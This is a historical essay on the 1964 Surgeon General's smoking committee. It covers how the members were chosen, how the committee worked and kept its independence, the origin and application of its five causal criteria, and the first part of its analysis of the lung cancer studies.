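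Dorn was particularly useful because he had run one of the biggest epidemiological studies and knew where such studies could go wrong. At the first meeting Cochran proposed that Dorn tell the members what he considered the studies' main weaknesses, and the two worked together over the following months. Researchers also reprogrammed some prospective studies to answer the committee's questions, and Hammond's figures became an important part of the committee's evidence.

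This arrangement resembles a trial, in which expert witnesses supply the knowledge and a jury with no stake in the case decides. It meets much of Rutstein's objection. But unlike a jury, the committee did not hear its witnesses in open court. Terry had suggested hearings with public transcripts, and Hundley proposed questioning Hammond, Berkson and the tobacco companies. The members thought it was too early for hearings and never held any. After the first meeting, the only long outside presentation to the full committee came from the tobacco companies.

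The committee took sole responsibility for its judgments, but it wrote that consultants had done some of the initial reviews of the studies. The acknowledgements list each person's name and post but not what he or she did, so a reader cannot tell from them how much a scientist barred from membership shaped the text. Public hearings would have made that influence visible and given critics on both sides a chance to challenge it.

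### Money, public statements and private opinions

The rule treated a public statement as a sign of bias, but a financial interest is a stronger reason for suspicion. Someone whose income depends on a particular answer has a reason to prefer it regardless of the evidence. The selection criteria barred anyone who would represent an organisation, but research grants appear in neither the July criteria nor Hamill's own list. The rule excluded Lilienfeld, but a scientist who had tobacco money and had expressed no public opinion could have qualified.

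A scientist who has published a conclusion has some pride invested in it, but he can still change his mind, as the surgeon Evarts Graham did. Graham challenged the claim by two other surgeons, Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey, that smoking was linked to lung cancer. After studying the question, he and Wynder concluded in 1950 that smoking was at least one important factor. Graham died in 1957, but the 1962 rule would have barred him for either opinion.

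A private opinion can bias someone just as much as a published one, and it is much harder to detect. Hamill looked for such opinions when he interviewed candidates, but he still chose smokers who Shopland thought were reluctant at first to blame cigarettes.

The rule was a poor test for bias, because it missed financial interests and unspoken opinions and excluded the people who knew most. It worked much better as protection against attack, because it left opponents with no old speech or article by a member to quote. Kraybill's case shows how little it took to make someone a liability to the committee.

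Terry was probably right to adopt this rule for the ten members, though mainly because of the circumstances. Most of the evidence was already in print, and many of the excluded scientists were willing to explain it. The earlier verdicts had lacked trust, which more expertise on the panel would not have supplied. The rule would have been much harder to defend if a few specialists had held the important data and refused to share it, or if the country had needed an answer in weeks.

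## How did the committee work, and who controlled it?

The committee's members assessed the evidence in their spare time, and only William Cochran took a sabbatical. The full committee met nine times between November 1962 and December 1963, usually over a weekend, with each meeting lasting two to four days. Most meetings took place three floors underground at the National Library of Medicine in Bethesda, Maryland, in an enclosure that the staff called the Bull Pen. LeMaistre and colleagues recall that it had no doors and walls less than six feet high, so staff at nearby desks could hear the arguments.

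The committee's ten members had about 7,000 papers to review. That figure probably combines some 6,000 articles summarised in an existing handbook with 1,100 more recent titles that the library listed for them. Even with only one reader per paper, each member would have had to read nearly two a day for thirteen months, so they relied heavily on 155 consultants.

### From a stack of papers to a chapter

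At the first meeting Hundley, Terry's deputy, said the committee really had one question to answer, which was whether smoking was a serious enough hazard to require action. He wanted the simplest route to an answer and listed several ways to proceed, including hiring a firm to do the staff work and declaring the case already settled, though he recommended neither of these. The members wanted to assess the evidence before deciding what question it could answer. That evening some of them drew up an outline at the Dodge House, where most of the committee was staying, and the next day they divided up the subject.

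Walter Burdette covered lung cancer, Charles LeMaistre the other lung diseases, John Hickam the heart and blood vessels, and Leonard Schuman the remaining diseases. Cochran covered overall death rates. Louis Fieser covered the chemistry of smoke and Maurice Seevers the smoking habit, while Emmanuel Farber and Jacob Furth studied changes in lung tissue.

The committee described three stages of review in its 1964 Public Health Service report. One member, or sometimes a consultant, first assessed the studies on a topic. A subcommittee then reviewed that assessment and drafted conclusions, and the full committee debated and revised them. Reviewers had to judge whether a study was sound, based on factors such as its design, its controls and the investigator's freedom from bias. They judged separately whether the investigator's interpretation followed from the data, so the committee could use a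 study's figures even if it rejected the conclusions.

For example, Fieser asked Milton Orchin, a chemist at the University of Cincinnati, to survey the cancer-causing compounds in tobacco smoke, and they presented a joint paper in March 1963. Several outside scientists criticised it. Two wanted a list of the compounds with their quantities. Howard Andervont of the National Cancer Institute questioned the claim that only burned tobacco causes cancer, because Ernst Wynder had produced tumours in mice with an extract of unburned cigarettes. Another reviewer warned that nobody had proved that the pure compounds cause cancer in humans. The committee accepted the paper after a long discussion but asked for it to be combined with one of Burdette's.

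Not every topic went through the stages in the same way. Hickam, Cochran, Fieser and Seevers preferred to start alone and consult experts later, while most of the others worked with subcommittees from the start. The committee dropped its original plan to cover everything about tobacco, air pollution and human constitution because it found the plan unworkable. It admitted in the 1964 report that describing the work afterwards made the work look more orderly than it had been.

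Federal procedure could easily have stalled the committee's work. Security clearance for consultants usually took one to four months, until Terry arranged for most to be cleared within days. Schuman's office in Minnesota paid the consultants' travel costs from a grant that began at $10,000, which avoided the usual government paperwork.

### Evidence from the tobacco industry

Eleven consultants reviewed the industry-funded handbook by Larson, Haag and Silvette, and only one thought its findings were unbiased. Lewis Robbins, a physician in the Public Health Service's Division of Chronic Diseases, read the material on lung cancer and called it slanted in favour of the industry. The committee members therefore had to assess the studies from before 1958 themselves, which added greatly to their work.

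The reviewers were not entirely neutral either. The Service's Cancer Control Program supplied several of the reviews, and its assistant chief for research, Daniel Horn, had helped to run the American Cancer Society's prospective study. But the committee's solution did not depend on the reviewers being right, because members who went back to the original papers did not need to trust the book's conclusions. When the committee published an account of its methods, it called the book "a basic reference source" and did not mention the complaints of bias. Larson himself agreed to write a summary of nicotine's effects for Seevers.

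Unpublished research was harder to obtain. Arthur D. Little, a research firm in Cambridge, Massachusetts, had done extensive testing for the cigarette maker Liggett & Myers. Charles Kensler, who directed the firm's life sciences work, offered its data in November 1962. He later promised to keep the factual summaries separate from the firm's interpretation.

At a meeting in January, Fieser surprised his colleagues by telling them he had once been a consultant to Arthur D. Little. He was also the member responsible for the chemistry of smoke, the subject on which the firm had the most to offer. Nobody appears to have asked him to step aside. At the same meeting he said there was no proof linking the cancer-causing compounds in smoke to lung cancer, but LeMaistre and colleagues report that he changed his mind before the end of the year. The outside criticism of his paper also limited how much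 his view could shape the chapter.

The committee agreed to accept written material from the firm and Liggett & Myers. Farber proposed that the companies describe all their research so that each member could ask for what he needed. This would have worked only if the companies had agreed to full disclosure, and they never did. The committee wrote in 1964 that it had invited all the major manufacturers to submit information and had considered their replies, but it did not explain there how much weight it gave them. Its reviewers could check the quality of what a company sent, but they could not tell what the company had held back.

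### Observers, minutes and a thin record

Officials from the White House science office and four other federal bodies attended the early meetings to keep their agencies informed. On the first day Seevers asked how the discussions could stay confidential if people were there to report on them. Hundley replied that he would look for a solution, but the observers returned in January, when he argued that their agencies needed to prepare for Phase II. Schuman saw some value in their presence, but most of the others thought it inhibited discussion. On 2 July 1963 Hundley wrote to tell the agencies that the meetings were closed.

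The Public Health Service also planned to send the meeting minutes to other agencies. The members objected and said that, if necessary, they would refuse to approve any minutes until the study was over, so that none could become an official record. Hundley thought they were exaggerating the risk.

As a result, the committee left a poor record of its own arguments. Official verbatim minutes exist only for the first two full meetings. A private agency also recorded a special meeting on how lung cancer develops, held in Toronto in May 1963. Hundley wrote minutes of the other meetings, but these went to Terry and not to the members, who never had a chance to correct them. LeMaistre and Shopland found Hundley's minutes in the National Archives about forty years later and thought they were often inaccurate. They also found that people had rifled through the committee's files and that some of the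 special reports were missing.

The evidence for the first two meetings is therefore fairly good, and Hundley's own words show his impatience. For much of what happened later, historians depend on notes by an official whom the members came to distrust, or on the recollections of the members and their staff, some of which conflict. The book says in one place that the handover from Peter Hamill to Eugene Guthrie was smooth, and in another that there was no transition at all.

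### The clash of May 1963

Terry told the members at the first meeting that there would be no time limit and no restrictions on what they could report. In January he repeated the promise, said he would let nobody put "undue pressure" on them, and warned that rushed studies had sometimes ended in fiasco. The members regarded this as a covenant. But when Terry announced their names in October 1962, he had said he expected the review to be finished by the summer of 1963. LeMaistre and colleagues think many people took this for a promise too. In March Hundley presented a timetable for finishing by the end of the year, and the committee adopted it.

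On Saturday 4 May, the second day of the fourth meeting, Hundley sent the staff away and told the committee that it had to finish promptly. He said the members could either stop their research and issue a report or hand the work to the Public Health Service to complete. He gave no reason. The members asked whether Terry had approved this and got no clear answer. When they asked to see Terry, Hundley said Terry was unavailable.

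The work was about half done. The cancer chapter needed rewriting, Cochran's analysis of the prospective studies was unfinished, and the members had not yet held the meeting where they would decide how to judge causes. They sent Hundley and Hamill out, argued among themselves, then called Hundley back but made no progress. After a second private discussion, Bayne-Jones gave Hundley their terms. The committee alone would write the report, and nobody in the government would review or edit it before publication. If the Service refused, all ten members would resign and explain why at a press conference that day. Hundley left the room and soon returned to accept.

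The threat was powerful because the government could not easily have replaced them. A new committee would have needed another round of nominations and vetoes, and the resignations would have confirmed suspicions that the inquiry was a sham. Hundley's alternative, having the Public Health Service complete the report, would also have defeated the purpose of appointing the committee, because the Service had blamed smoking since 1957.

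A report issued in May would have lacked the analysis that was meant to set it apart from earlier verdicts. One argument for speed was that about 41,000 Americans had died of lung cancer in 1962 and smokers were waiting for advice, but Hundley did not make that argument.

This account comes from LeMaistre, Farber and Hamill, who were all on the committee's side of the quarrel. LeMaistre and colleagues call Hundley's minutes of that day misleading "to the point of willful deception", and they give no later account from him. The outline is probably right, because Bayne-Jones referred to the episode in a 1966 interview and Hamill described it at length in 1969 and 1970, long before the book. The details of the private discussions are less certain, and Hamill was outside the room for at least some of them.

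Nobody knows whether Terry was behind the demand. None of the members ever asked him, which is odd given how seriously they took his promise. Hundley gave in quickly, which suggests that the plan may have been his own, since an official following orders would normally have needed permission to give in. But he could have telephoned someone while he was out of the room.

### Hamill's departure and the cancer chapter

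By the summer the chapters on heart disease and chronic lung disease were nearly complete, but the cancer chapter was not. Burdette, a surgeon and geneticist, had written drafts that gave a lot of space to heredity and too little to the studies comparing smokers with non-smokers. The committee had repeatedly suggested changes. Before exhaustion and his neck injury forced him to leave at the start of August, Hamill asked Schuman, the committee's only epidemiologist, to help.

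Schuman used his 30 days of holiday to work at the committee's offices in Bethesda from 13 August to 14 September. At the request of a staff official who was about to leave, he rewrote much of another member's draft of the chapter. LeMaistre and colleagues write that other members learned of this only when they began work on the book, decades later. So the most important chapter did not develop quite as the committee's description of its method implies, although the full committee still debated the result fiercely.

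Burdette accepted Schuman's reading of the population studies but still argued that heredity was also a significant cause of lung cancer. Schuman told several people during a break that he would resign if Burdette's view prevailed. The committee backed Schuman. Burdette then told Bayne-Jones that he felt he had wasted months of work and was also thinking of resigning, but Bayne-Jones persuaded him to stay. The final chapter combined both men's work but used more of Schuman's.

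Losing either man would have been especially damaging because all ten members had agreed, before Terry appointed them, that the final report needed unanimous approval. Requiring unanimity makes strong conclusions hard to reach. Suppose each of ten members has a 90% chance of accepting a conclusion, independently of the others. A majority will accept it more than 99% of the time, but all ten will accept it only about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). The real members argued with one another for a year, so their judgments were not independent, but any one of them could still hold out for weaker wording. A firm conclusion that all ten approved therefore deserves more confidence than the same conclusion approved by a majority vote.

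The rule also hid disagreement. Readers in 1964 saw ten members' names and no dissent, and could not have known that two of them had considered resigning over the most important chapter.

### Publication without government approval

After May, neither Terry nor the White House had any right to clear the text. The government still knew about the committee's work, because Hundley chaired or co-chaired all nine meetings and Public Health Service staff edited the report. Guthrie's staff checked references and suggested changes in wording, but he insisted that the committee approve any substantive change. Consultants also reviewed parts of the text, so the report received outside scientific criticism before publication. The public and the tobacco companies had no draft to comment on.

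Officials feared that a leak would disturb the stock market, a worry Kennedy had raised in 1962. Guthrie split the text among several printing firms around Washington so that none had all of it. They printed at night with a member of the committee's staff present, and waste paper went into bags for burning. The committee members corrected numbered proofs at their last meeting, just before Christmas. The finished copies reached the State Department on Friday 10 January 1964 and stayed overnight in a locked room with a guard outside. Terry released the report on Saturday morning, when the market was closed.

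The committee's independence also put its members' reputations at risk. They advised Surgeon General Terry, who had not approved their findings and could reject them. Hamill later told LeMaistre that the members had staked their good names on the report, and that the responsibility was "yours and no one else's". Terry officially accepted the report more than two weeks after its release, without changing a word.

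## What did the committee mean by "a cause", and where did its five criteria come from?

All ten members had to approve every conclusion, so they needed to agree on what it meant to call smoking a cause. They argued about the word at several meetings and gave their answer in *Criteria for Judgment*, a three-page chapter near the start of the 1964 report.

According to LeMaistre and colleagues, the tobacco companies had dismissed earlier verdicts as "merely statistical associations", and the committee members expected the same response unless they showed how they had got from statistics to causes. Some scientists doubted that another review was worthwhile. Michael Shimkin, who had helped to write the 1959 review, called the group the "Flat Earth Committee", because it would study all the evidence that the earth was round, then all the evidence that it was flat, and decide that it was round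 after all.

### Why statistics could not settle the question

The committee agreed with the companies that "statistical methods cannot establish proof of a causal relationship in an association". It held that deciding whether an association is causal takes judgment that goes beyond any statement of probability. It divided the work into two steps, first establishing that smokers get a disease more often than non-smokers, and only then asking whether smoking is the reason.

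A statistical test shows how easily chance alone could have produced a difference between two groups, but it cannot show that the groups were otherwise alike. If city air were the real cause of lung cancer and smokers were more likely to live in cities, a larger study would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain.

Studies can agree because they share the same error. *Introduction and Approach to Causal Inference*, the opening chapter of the Surgeon General's 2004 report on smoking, gives the example of hormone replacement therapy. Repeated studies found less heart disease among women who took hormones, but a large trial that assigned women to hormones at random found more cardiovascular disease among those who got them. Women who chose the therapy had probably differed from other women in ways that protected their hearts, and in much the same ways each time, so repeating the studies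 did not expose the error.

For the second step, the committee proposed five criteria: the consistency, strength, specificity, temporal relationship and coherence of the association. It said that no single criterion was "an all-sufficient basis for judgment", and it gave no rule for combining them.

Ward (2009), in *The role of causal criteria in causal inferences*, argues that using such criteria to infer a cause is an inference to the best explanation, rather than a deduction or an induction. In this kind of inference, one accepts the account that explains the facts better than its rivals do. Ward thinks such inferences are weak, and that the criteria are mainly useful for picking out associations that deserve closer study. He is right that meeting the criteria does not guarantee a cause, but how weak the inference is depends on how good the rival explanations are. The committee had to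 examine those rivals separately, because one cannot judge them from a list of criteria alone.

### Two awkward men

Some men who have never smoked die of lung cancer, and some heavy smokers live to old age without getting it. In the American Cancer Society's prospective study, lung cancer killed 15 men who had never smoked, and more than 99% of the cigarette smokers did not die of it during the 44 months of follow-up.

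The non-smoker shows that lung cancer can occur without smoking, so smoking is not a necessary cause of the disease. The old smoker shows that smoking does not always produce lung cancer, so it is not a sufficient cause either. Anyone who thinks a cause must be both necessary and sufficient can cite either man to argue that smoking does not cause lung cancer.

The committee wrote that no member used "cause" in an absolute sense, and that none was "so naive as to insist upon mono-etiology", the idea that a disease has a single cause.

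Abraham Lilienfeld, one of the epidemiologists whom the rule against public positions kept off the committee, had made the same point in January 1957 in *Epidemiological Methods and Inferences in Studies of Noninfectious Diseases*. He wrote that the tubercle bacillus is necessary for tuberculosis but not sufficient, because many people who carry it never fall ill. He thought a given cause of cancer might not even be necessary, since several different agents could probably produce the same disease.

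### Factor, determinant or cause

The members considered the words "factor", "determinant" and "cause". They found "factor" too weak because it can mean any source of variation, and not every source of variation is a cause. They defined a "determinant" as a factor without which the others are "impotent", such as hormones in breast cancer. They chose "cause" because people generally used it and it could convey "a significant, effectual, relationship" between an agent and a disease.

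This hardly defines "cause", since "effectual" just means having an effect. The 2004 Surgeon General's report concluded that the committee could neither define "cause" precisely nor replace it with another word.

The remark about determinants is a bigger problem, because if smoking were a determinant of lung cancer in the committee's sense, people who had never smoked could not get the disease. The chapter does not call smoking a determinant, but a reader could easily conclude that the committee thought it was one. The chapter's example of a factor that is powerless by itself is genetic susceptibility, and heredity was the main rival to smoking as an explanation of lung cancer. LeMaistre and colleagues repeat the idea and say that the members wrote the chapter with this understanding of cause.

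A later model removes the difficulty by showing how most cases of lung cancer can require smoking while others occur without it. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) describes a sufficient cause as a set of component causes that produce the disease when they are all present. Suppose some men get lung cancer from smoking combined with one inherited weakness, and others get it from radiation combined with another. In the first group, smoking is a determinant because the inherited weakness does nothing without it. The man who never smoked got his cancer from a different set of causes.

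The committee did not have this model, but Lilienfeld had published a simpler one. In his diagram, several outside factors, each acting independently, change the cells, and the changed cells develop into the disease. The change in the cells is necessary and sufficient for the disease, but none of the outside factors has to be either. He added that the outside factors still matter most for prevention, because they are what people can change.

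### More than a raised probability

Even if a cause need not be necessary or sufficient, defining it as whatever makes the disease more likely is too loose, as Kaufman and Poole (2000) show in *Looking Back on "Causal Thinking in the Health Sciences"*. Men with nicotine-stained fingers get lung cancer more often than other men, but giving smokers latex gloves to keep their fingers clean would not prevent any cases.

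Suppose that 5,000 of 10,000 men smoke and that 4,000 of the smokers have stained fingers. Suppose also that 10% of smokers and 1% of non-smokers get lung cancer, whether or not their fingers are stained.

| | Men | Lung cancers | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stained fingers | 4,000 | 400 | 10% |
| Clean fingers | 6,000 | 150 | 2.5% |

Men with stained fingers have four times the risk of lung cancer. If every smoker wore gloves to prevent stains, there would still be 550 cancers, compared with 100 if none of the men had ever smoked.

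Kaufman and Poole put the distinction in symbols. Pr(Y | X = x) is the probability of the outcome Y among people who have X at level x. Pr(Y | Set(X = x)) is the probability of Y if someone intervened to set X to x. Both probabilities change with X if X is a cause of Y, but only the first changes if X is stained fingers. Epidemiologists call this definition of a cause counterfactual because it compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise.

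In 1957 Lilienfeld proposed calling a factor a cause of a disease if reducing people's exposure to it reduces the number who get the disease. The committee did not state this definition explicitly, but it is the most sensible reading of "effectual", and it suits an inquiry into a health hazard. It also handles both awkward cases, because it is a claim about how many people get lung cancer, not about any one of them. If smoking accounts for the whole tenfold difference in death rates that the Cancer Society's study found, then without smoking about nine in ten of the smokers' lung cancer deaths would not have happened when they did, though nobody can say which ones.

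Epidemiologists still disagree about how far to take the counterfactual idea. Kaufman and Poole think it has clarified the subject. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* warns against a strict version, in which observational studies count only so far as they imitate a randomised trial. It defends the older practice, which grew out of the smoking debate, of combining evidence from populations, patients, tissues and laboratories. The committee followed that practice. One can accept the counterfactual meaning of "cause" and still use many kinds of evidence to decide whether something is a cause.

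### "A cause", "a major cause", "a significant cause"

The committee ended the chapter by saying that it had chosen the phrases "a cause", "a major cause", "a significant cause" and "a causal association" deliberately, and that they affirmed its conviction. It did not say how the phrases differed. "Major" could mean that smoking caused many deaths, that it multiplied the risk many times, or that the members were very sure. According to the 2004 Surgeon General's report, it was no longer possible to tell which of these the committee had intended.

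The committee did not always keep to its own vocabulary. It called smoking "a significant factor in the causation" of cancer of the larynx in men. Parascandola and colleagues count this as a causal verdict, and it reads like one, but the committee had said that "factor" could mean something less than a cause.

Lilienfeld had already set out a clearer scheme, with three levels of evidence: enough to justify more research, enough to justify preventive action, and enough for scientists to treat the causal claim as proved. He noted that a health officer responsible for a population might reasonably act on less evidence than a researcher would want. Using his levels, a committee could have stated separately how sure it was and what that degree of certainty justified.

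Later Surgeon General's reports kept the loose wording. The 1971 report called smoking a "likely risk factor" for disease of the arteries in the limbs, the 1973 report called it a "major risk factor", and the 1989 report called it "a cause of and the most powerful risk factor" for the disease. The 2004 report replaced such phrases with four grades of evidence: sufficient to infer a causal relationship, suggestive but not sufficient, inadequate to decide, and suggestive of no causal relationship. It discussed the number of people affected under a separate heading.

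The vagueness of "a cause" may have helped the members agree. Walter Burdette believed that heredity was also a significant cause of lung cancer, and he could sign a statement that smoking was "a cause" and still hold that view. There is no record of any member saying that this helped, but a committee that needed ten signatures had good reason to prefer wording that allowed for other causes.

### Why Koch's postulates did not fit

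In the late nineteenth century, the German bacteriologist Robert Koch developed a famous test for the causes of disease from ideas of the anatomist Jakob Henle. By the committee's time, tobacco companies had been using it in their own defence for years. Evans (1991), in *Causation and disease*, gives three conditions. The parasite must occur in every case of the disease. It must not occur in other diseases as a chance, harmless parasite. It must be able to produce the disease again after researchers have isolated it from the body and grown it repeatedly in pure culture.

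Cigarettes fail all three of Koch's conditions. Some people with lung cancer have never smoked, and many smokers have other diseases. Smoke can't be grown in culture, and no doctor could try to give healthy people lung cancer. These failures are only weak evidence against cigarettes as a cause, because Koch designed the conditions to identify which microbe causes a particular infection. The conditions rest on the assumption that each disease has a single necessary cause, which the committee rejected.

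The postulates turned out to be too strict even for infections. Evans noted in 1967 that several agents could produce the same respiratory illness, and that one virus could produce several illnesses. In 1968 Werner Henle and his colleagues showed that the Epstein-Barr virus causes infectious mononucleosis (glandular fever), although it met none of the postulates. Researchers had to rely instead on antibody evidence, such as the fact that only people who lacked the antibody caught the disease. These findings came too late for the committee, but they support its decision to look for other criteria.

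### The five criteria

The chapter names the criteria without defining them. Their meaning comes from how the committee applied them to lung cancer, from the explanations of Reuel Stallones, who drafted them, and from later Surgeon General's reports.

An association is consistent if different investigators find it at different times, in different places and with different methods. Consistency makes chance an unlikely explanation, and it is evidence against any confounding factor that was present in only some of the studies. It is not evidence against a factor present in all of them, as the hormone studies showed. An inherited trait that made people both smoke and get cancer would be such a factor.

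Strength is the size of the association, which Stallones illustrated with smokers' ten- to twelvefold risk of lung cancer. A large ratio is hard to explain away. Lilienfeld had used this argument against the statistician Joseph Berkson, who calculated that a hypothetical method of recruiting men for a prospective study could by itself make smokers' lung cancer death rate look 1.5 times that of non-smokers, but Hammond had observed ratios from 3 to 17, depending on age.

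Strength is less useful as a measure of how potent a cause is because, as Rothman and Greenland point out, it depends on how common the other components are. Suppose that 1 person in 1,000 gets lung cancer regardless of smoking, and that smoking also causes it in everyone with a certain susceptibility. If 1% of people are susceptible, about 11 in 1,000 smokers get the disease and the ratio is 11. If only 0.1% are susceptible, about 2 in 1,000 get it and the ratio is 2, even though smoke does the same thing to a susceptible lung in both populations. A weak association can therefore be causal, though it is harder to distinguish from confounding.

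Specificity is the degree to which an exposure is linked to only one disease, and that disease to only that exposure. Asbestos and mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the lung, come close to the ideal. This criterion comes from Koch, and it fits poorly with the committee's view that diseases have many causes and its knowledge that smokers had higher death rates from several diseases. The 2004 Surgeon General's report says that specificity strengthens a causal claim but that the lack of it does not weaken one. It credits this view to the epidemiologist Philip Sartwell, who published it in 1960, so the committee could have adopted it.

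The temporal relationship criterion requires the cause to come before the effect. It is the only one of the five criteria that every true cause must meet, but meeting it proves very little, since many things happen before a man gets lung cancer.

An association is coherent if it fits what else scientists know about the disease. Parascandola and colleagues found that the committee used coherence as a broad category, which covered whether heavier smokers were at greater risk, whether lung cancer deaths had risen along with cigarette sales, and whether the biology made sense. Stallones explained it as meaning that no important fact about the disease should remain unexplained "with cigarette smoking as the predominant cause".

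Lilienfeld considered coherence with biology the most important test, but he also knew that it could mislead when the accepted theory was wrong. In the London cholera epidemic of 1848–49, the statistician William Farr found 102 deaths per 10,000 people living less than 20 feet above sea level and only 7 per 10,000 at 340 to 360 feet. Doctors believed that cholera came from foul air, which gathers in low places, so Farr's figures seemed to confirm their theory. At about the same time, John Snow correctly linked cholera to polluted water, but most doctors rejected his finding because it did not fit the foul-air theory. The death rate was higher on low ground because people there had been drinking dirtier water.

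Lilienfeld also noticed from Farr's figures that a health officer who moved people uphill would have reduced deaths, even though he would have been wrong about why. People can sometimes prevent a disease without understanding it, which was a good reason not to wait for every chemical detail of how smoke damages the lung.

### The cigarette wrapper

The account of where the criteria came from rests almost entirely on Peter Hamill, the committee's medical coordinator. He gave it in letters to LeMaistre and colleagues in 2006, 43 years after the events.

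Hamill had taken on the problem of causation himself and asked Leonard Schuman and William Cochran to help. They consulted epidemiologists for several months without finding an answer they could defend. In June 1963 Hamill arranged a three-day retreat at Saratoga Springs, New York. Cochran had to cancel at the last minute, so Schuman was the only committee member there. Two others joined him and Hamill: a medical statistician from the University of Pennsylvania, and Stallones, a professor of epidemiology at Berkeley.

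At dinner on the last day, Stallones wrote four criteria on the inner wrapper of a packet of Lucky Strikes: consistency, strength, specificity and coherence. He asked whether this wasn't what they had been talking about. The others agreed and added a fifth, the temporal relationship. They tried the list on several diseases with known causes and were satisfied that it worked. The full committee later debated it, revised it and adopted it unanimously. Hamill no longer had the wrapper, which he last remembered seeing in his shirt pocket.

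Nobody can check the details, because the wrapper is lost and Parascandola and colleagues found nothing in the committee's archived records that added to the published account of its reasoning. Still, Hamill's version is somewhat more believable because it gives most of the credit to Stallones, who was not on the committee or its staff, and people who embellish their memories usually do so in their own favour.

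Hamill's claims about the importance of the evening are more doubtful. He said that the criteria "revolutionized the field of epidemiology", and LeMaistre and colleagues write that the committee had to create new ones. But most of the content was already in print. In 1957 Lilienfeld had discussed the strength of an association, its fit with biology, and the extra confidence that comes from finding it in several ways, in the Public Health Service's own journal, *Public Health Reports*. The 2004 Surgeon General's report notes that many of the criteria had appeared in earlier work. It cites a 1959 paper by Lilienfeld, a 1960 paper by Sartwell, and Yerushalmy and Palmer's 1959 paper, *On the methodology of investigations of etiologic factors in chronic diseases*, which Hamill called especially valuable to his group.

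Debates about subjects besides smoking had led people to look for rules for judging causes. Jacob Yerushalmy had also attacked the physiologist Ancel Keys for relying on a correlation between national diets and deaths from heart disease. *Skepticism, statistical methods, and the cigarette* (2004) describes how researchers on both sides of the smoking debate in the 1950s wanted explicit standards for judging causes but could not agree on them.

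The people at Saratoga Springs picked the five criteria from a longer and messier existing discussion and gave them short names, and the committee then put its authority behind them. This helped, because a short list approved by ten scientists was much easier to use than many conflicting papers. But the chapter doesn't credit Stallones, Lilienfeld, Yerushalmy or anyone else for the list. Readers could easily suppose that the committee had thought of it unaided, and Hamill came to believe that Austin Bradford Hill had borrowed his similar list of 1965 from the committee's.

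### Did the committee fix its criteria in advance?

Parascandola and colleagues write that the 1964 report became a landmark because of its "explicit use of pre-stated criteria". The printed report does list the criteria in chapter 3 before applying them to lung cancer in chapter 9, and later panels that used the same list had it in advance, but the committee did not do its own work in that order.

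| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 1962 | The committee meets for the first time |
| Early May 1963 | Work on the criteria has only just begun |
| 26 May 1963 | Pathologists meet in Toronto to discuss how lung cancer develops |
| June 1963 | Stallones drafts the criteria at Saratoga Springs |
| October 1963 | The committee agrees that smoking causes lung cancer in men |

The committee acknowledged in its chapter that members usually debated the meaning of "cause" after they had studied the data, when they were already examining the wording of their conclusions.

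At the Toronto meeting, the pathologist Oscar Auerbach showed slides of smokers' airways in which cells became steadily more abnormal as they progressed towards cancer. Those present agreed that cigarette smoke produced these changes. Hamill recalled that the evidence was by then enough to say that smoking "can and does cause cancer of the lung", though population studies still had to confirm this and measure the effect. If his memory is right, he was already largely convinced when he went to Saratoga Springs a few weeks later. The committee had not finished analysing the seven prospective studies, but the group knew how lung cancer would score against the criteria. Some of the studies' results had been public for years, and Stallones quoted a ten- to twelvefold risk when he explained what he meant by strength.

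The order matters because people who have already seen the evidence can choose criteria that it meets. Suppose smoking were harmless, but each plausible criterion still had an even chance of being met. A panel that named five criteria in advance would find all five met only 3% of the time (½ to the fifth power). A panel that checked ten criteria first would find at least five met 62% of the time, and could then publish five of those. Real criteria overlap, so the figures would differ, but the second panel would still be more likely to find five that smoking met.

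The group at Saratoga Springs had limited freedom to choose criteria that would favor a verdict against smoking. Other scientists had already published most of the list, and any list had to require that a cause come before its effect. The best evidence that the group did not rig the test is that it included specificity, which was hard for smoking to meet because smokers were dying at higher rates from several diseases. However, the list has no separate criterion for experiments, which Lilienfeld had discussed at length and which would have made the case against smoking more difficult. The committee considered experiments only as part of the overall evidence. The criteria did not always lead to a verdict against smoking, since the committee declined to call it a cause of some other cancers.

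Even if the committee had fixed its list of five criteria in November 1962, its members would have had almost as much room for judgment in October 1963 as they actually had, because they set no thresholds. They never said how large a ratio counted as strong, how many studies had to agree, or how many diseases an exposure could be linked to before it stopped being specific.

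## How did the evidence on lung cancer measure up to the five criteria?

The committee considered its five criteria one at a time in chapter 9 of the 1964 Public Health Service report, with no thresholds to apply. Most of its evidence came from 29 retrospective studies, seven prospective studies and one pathologist's work on smokers' airways.

### Seven studies of a million men

The prospective studies covered about 1.1 million men in the United States, Canada and Britain, of whom about 65,000 died during follow-up. In this table, "observed" means lung cancer deaths among cigarette smokers, and "expected" means the number there would have been if those smokers had died of lung cancer at the same rates as non-smokers.

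| Group | Men | Months followed | Observed | Expected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British doctors (Doll and Hill) | 34,000 | 120 | 129 | 6.4 | 20.2 |
| Men in nine US states (Hammond and Horn) | 188,000 | 44 | 233 | 23.4 | 10.0 |
| US veterans (Dorn) | 248,000 | 78 | 519 | 43.3 | 12.0 |
| Californians in nine risky occupations | 67,000 | About 48 | 138 | 8.7 | 15.9 |
| Californian members of the American Legion | 60,000 | About 24 | 98 | 19.9 | 4.9 |
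| Canadian war pensioners | 78,000 | 72 | 317 | 27.1 | 11.7 |
| Men in 25 US states (Hammond) | 448,000 | About 22 | 399 | 41.5 | 9.6 |
| All seven | 1,123,000 | | 1,833 | 170.3 | 10.8 |

William Cochran, the committee's statistician, put the seven studies into comparable form. LeMaistre and colleagues report that in March 1963 he told the other members he was finding this very difficult, and they urged him to take whatever time and resources he needed. The research teams had sorted smokers differently, some by cigarettes and others by packs. For three of the studies, Cochran could get lung cancer deaths only for all cigarette smokers together, including men who had quit. Former smokers die of lung cancer less often than current ones, so including them probably made the ratios in those studies too low.

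Hammond and Horn had finished and published their study, but the other six teams sent the committee new figures that they had not yet released. The largest set came from Hammond's second study, which covered 1,085,000 people in 25 states. American Cancer Society volunteers had begun enrolling them in October 1959. The results for women were not ready, but the men alone made up two-fifths of the people in Cochran's tables.

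Cochran had to adjust for age before comparing death rates, because lung cancer becomes much more common as men get older. Suppose 5 per 100,000 non-smokers die of it each year in their early fifties, and 20 per 100,000 in their early sixties. Suppose the smokers in a study contribute 400,000 man-years in the younger group and 100,000 in the older one. At the non-smokers' rates, 20 smokers would die in each group, which makes 40 expected deaths. If 400 smokers actually die, the mortality ratio is 400/40, or 10.

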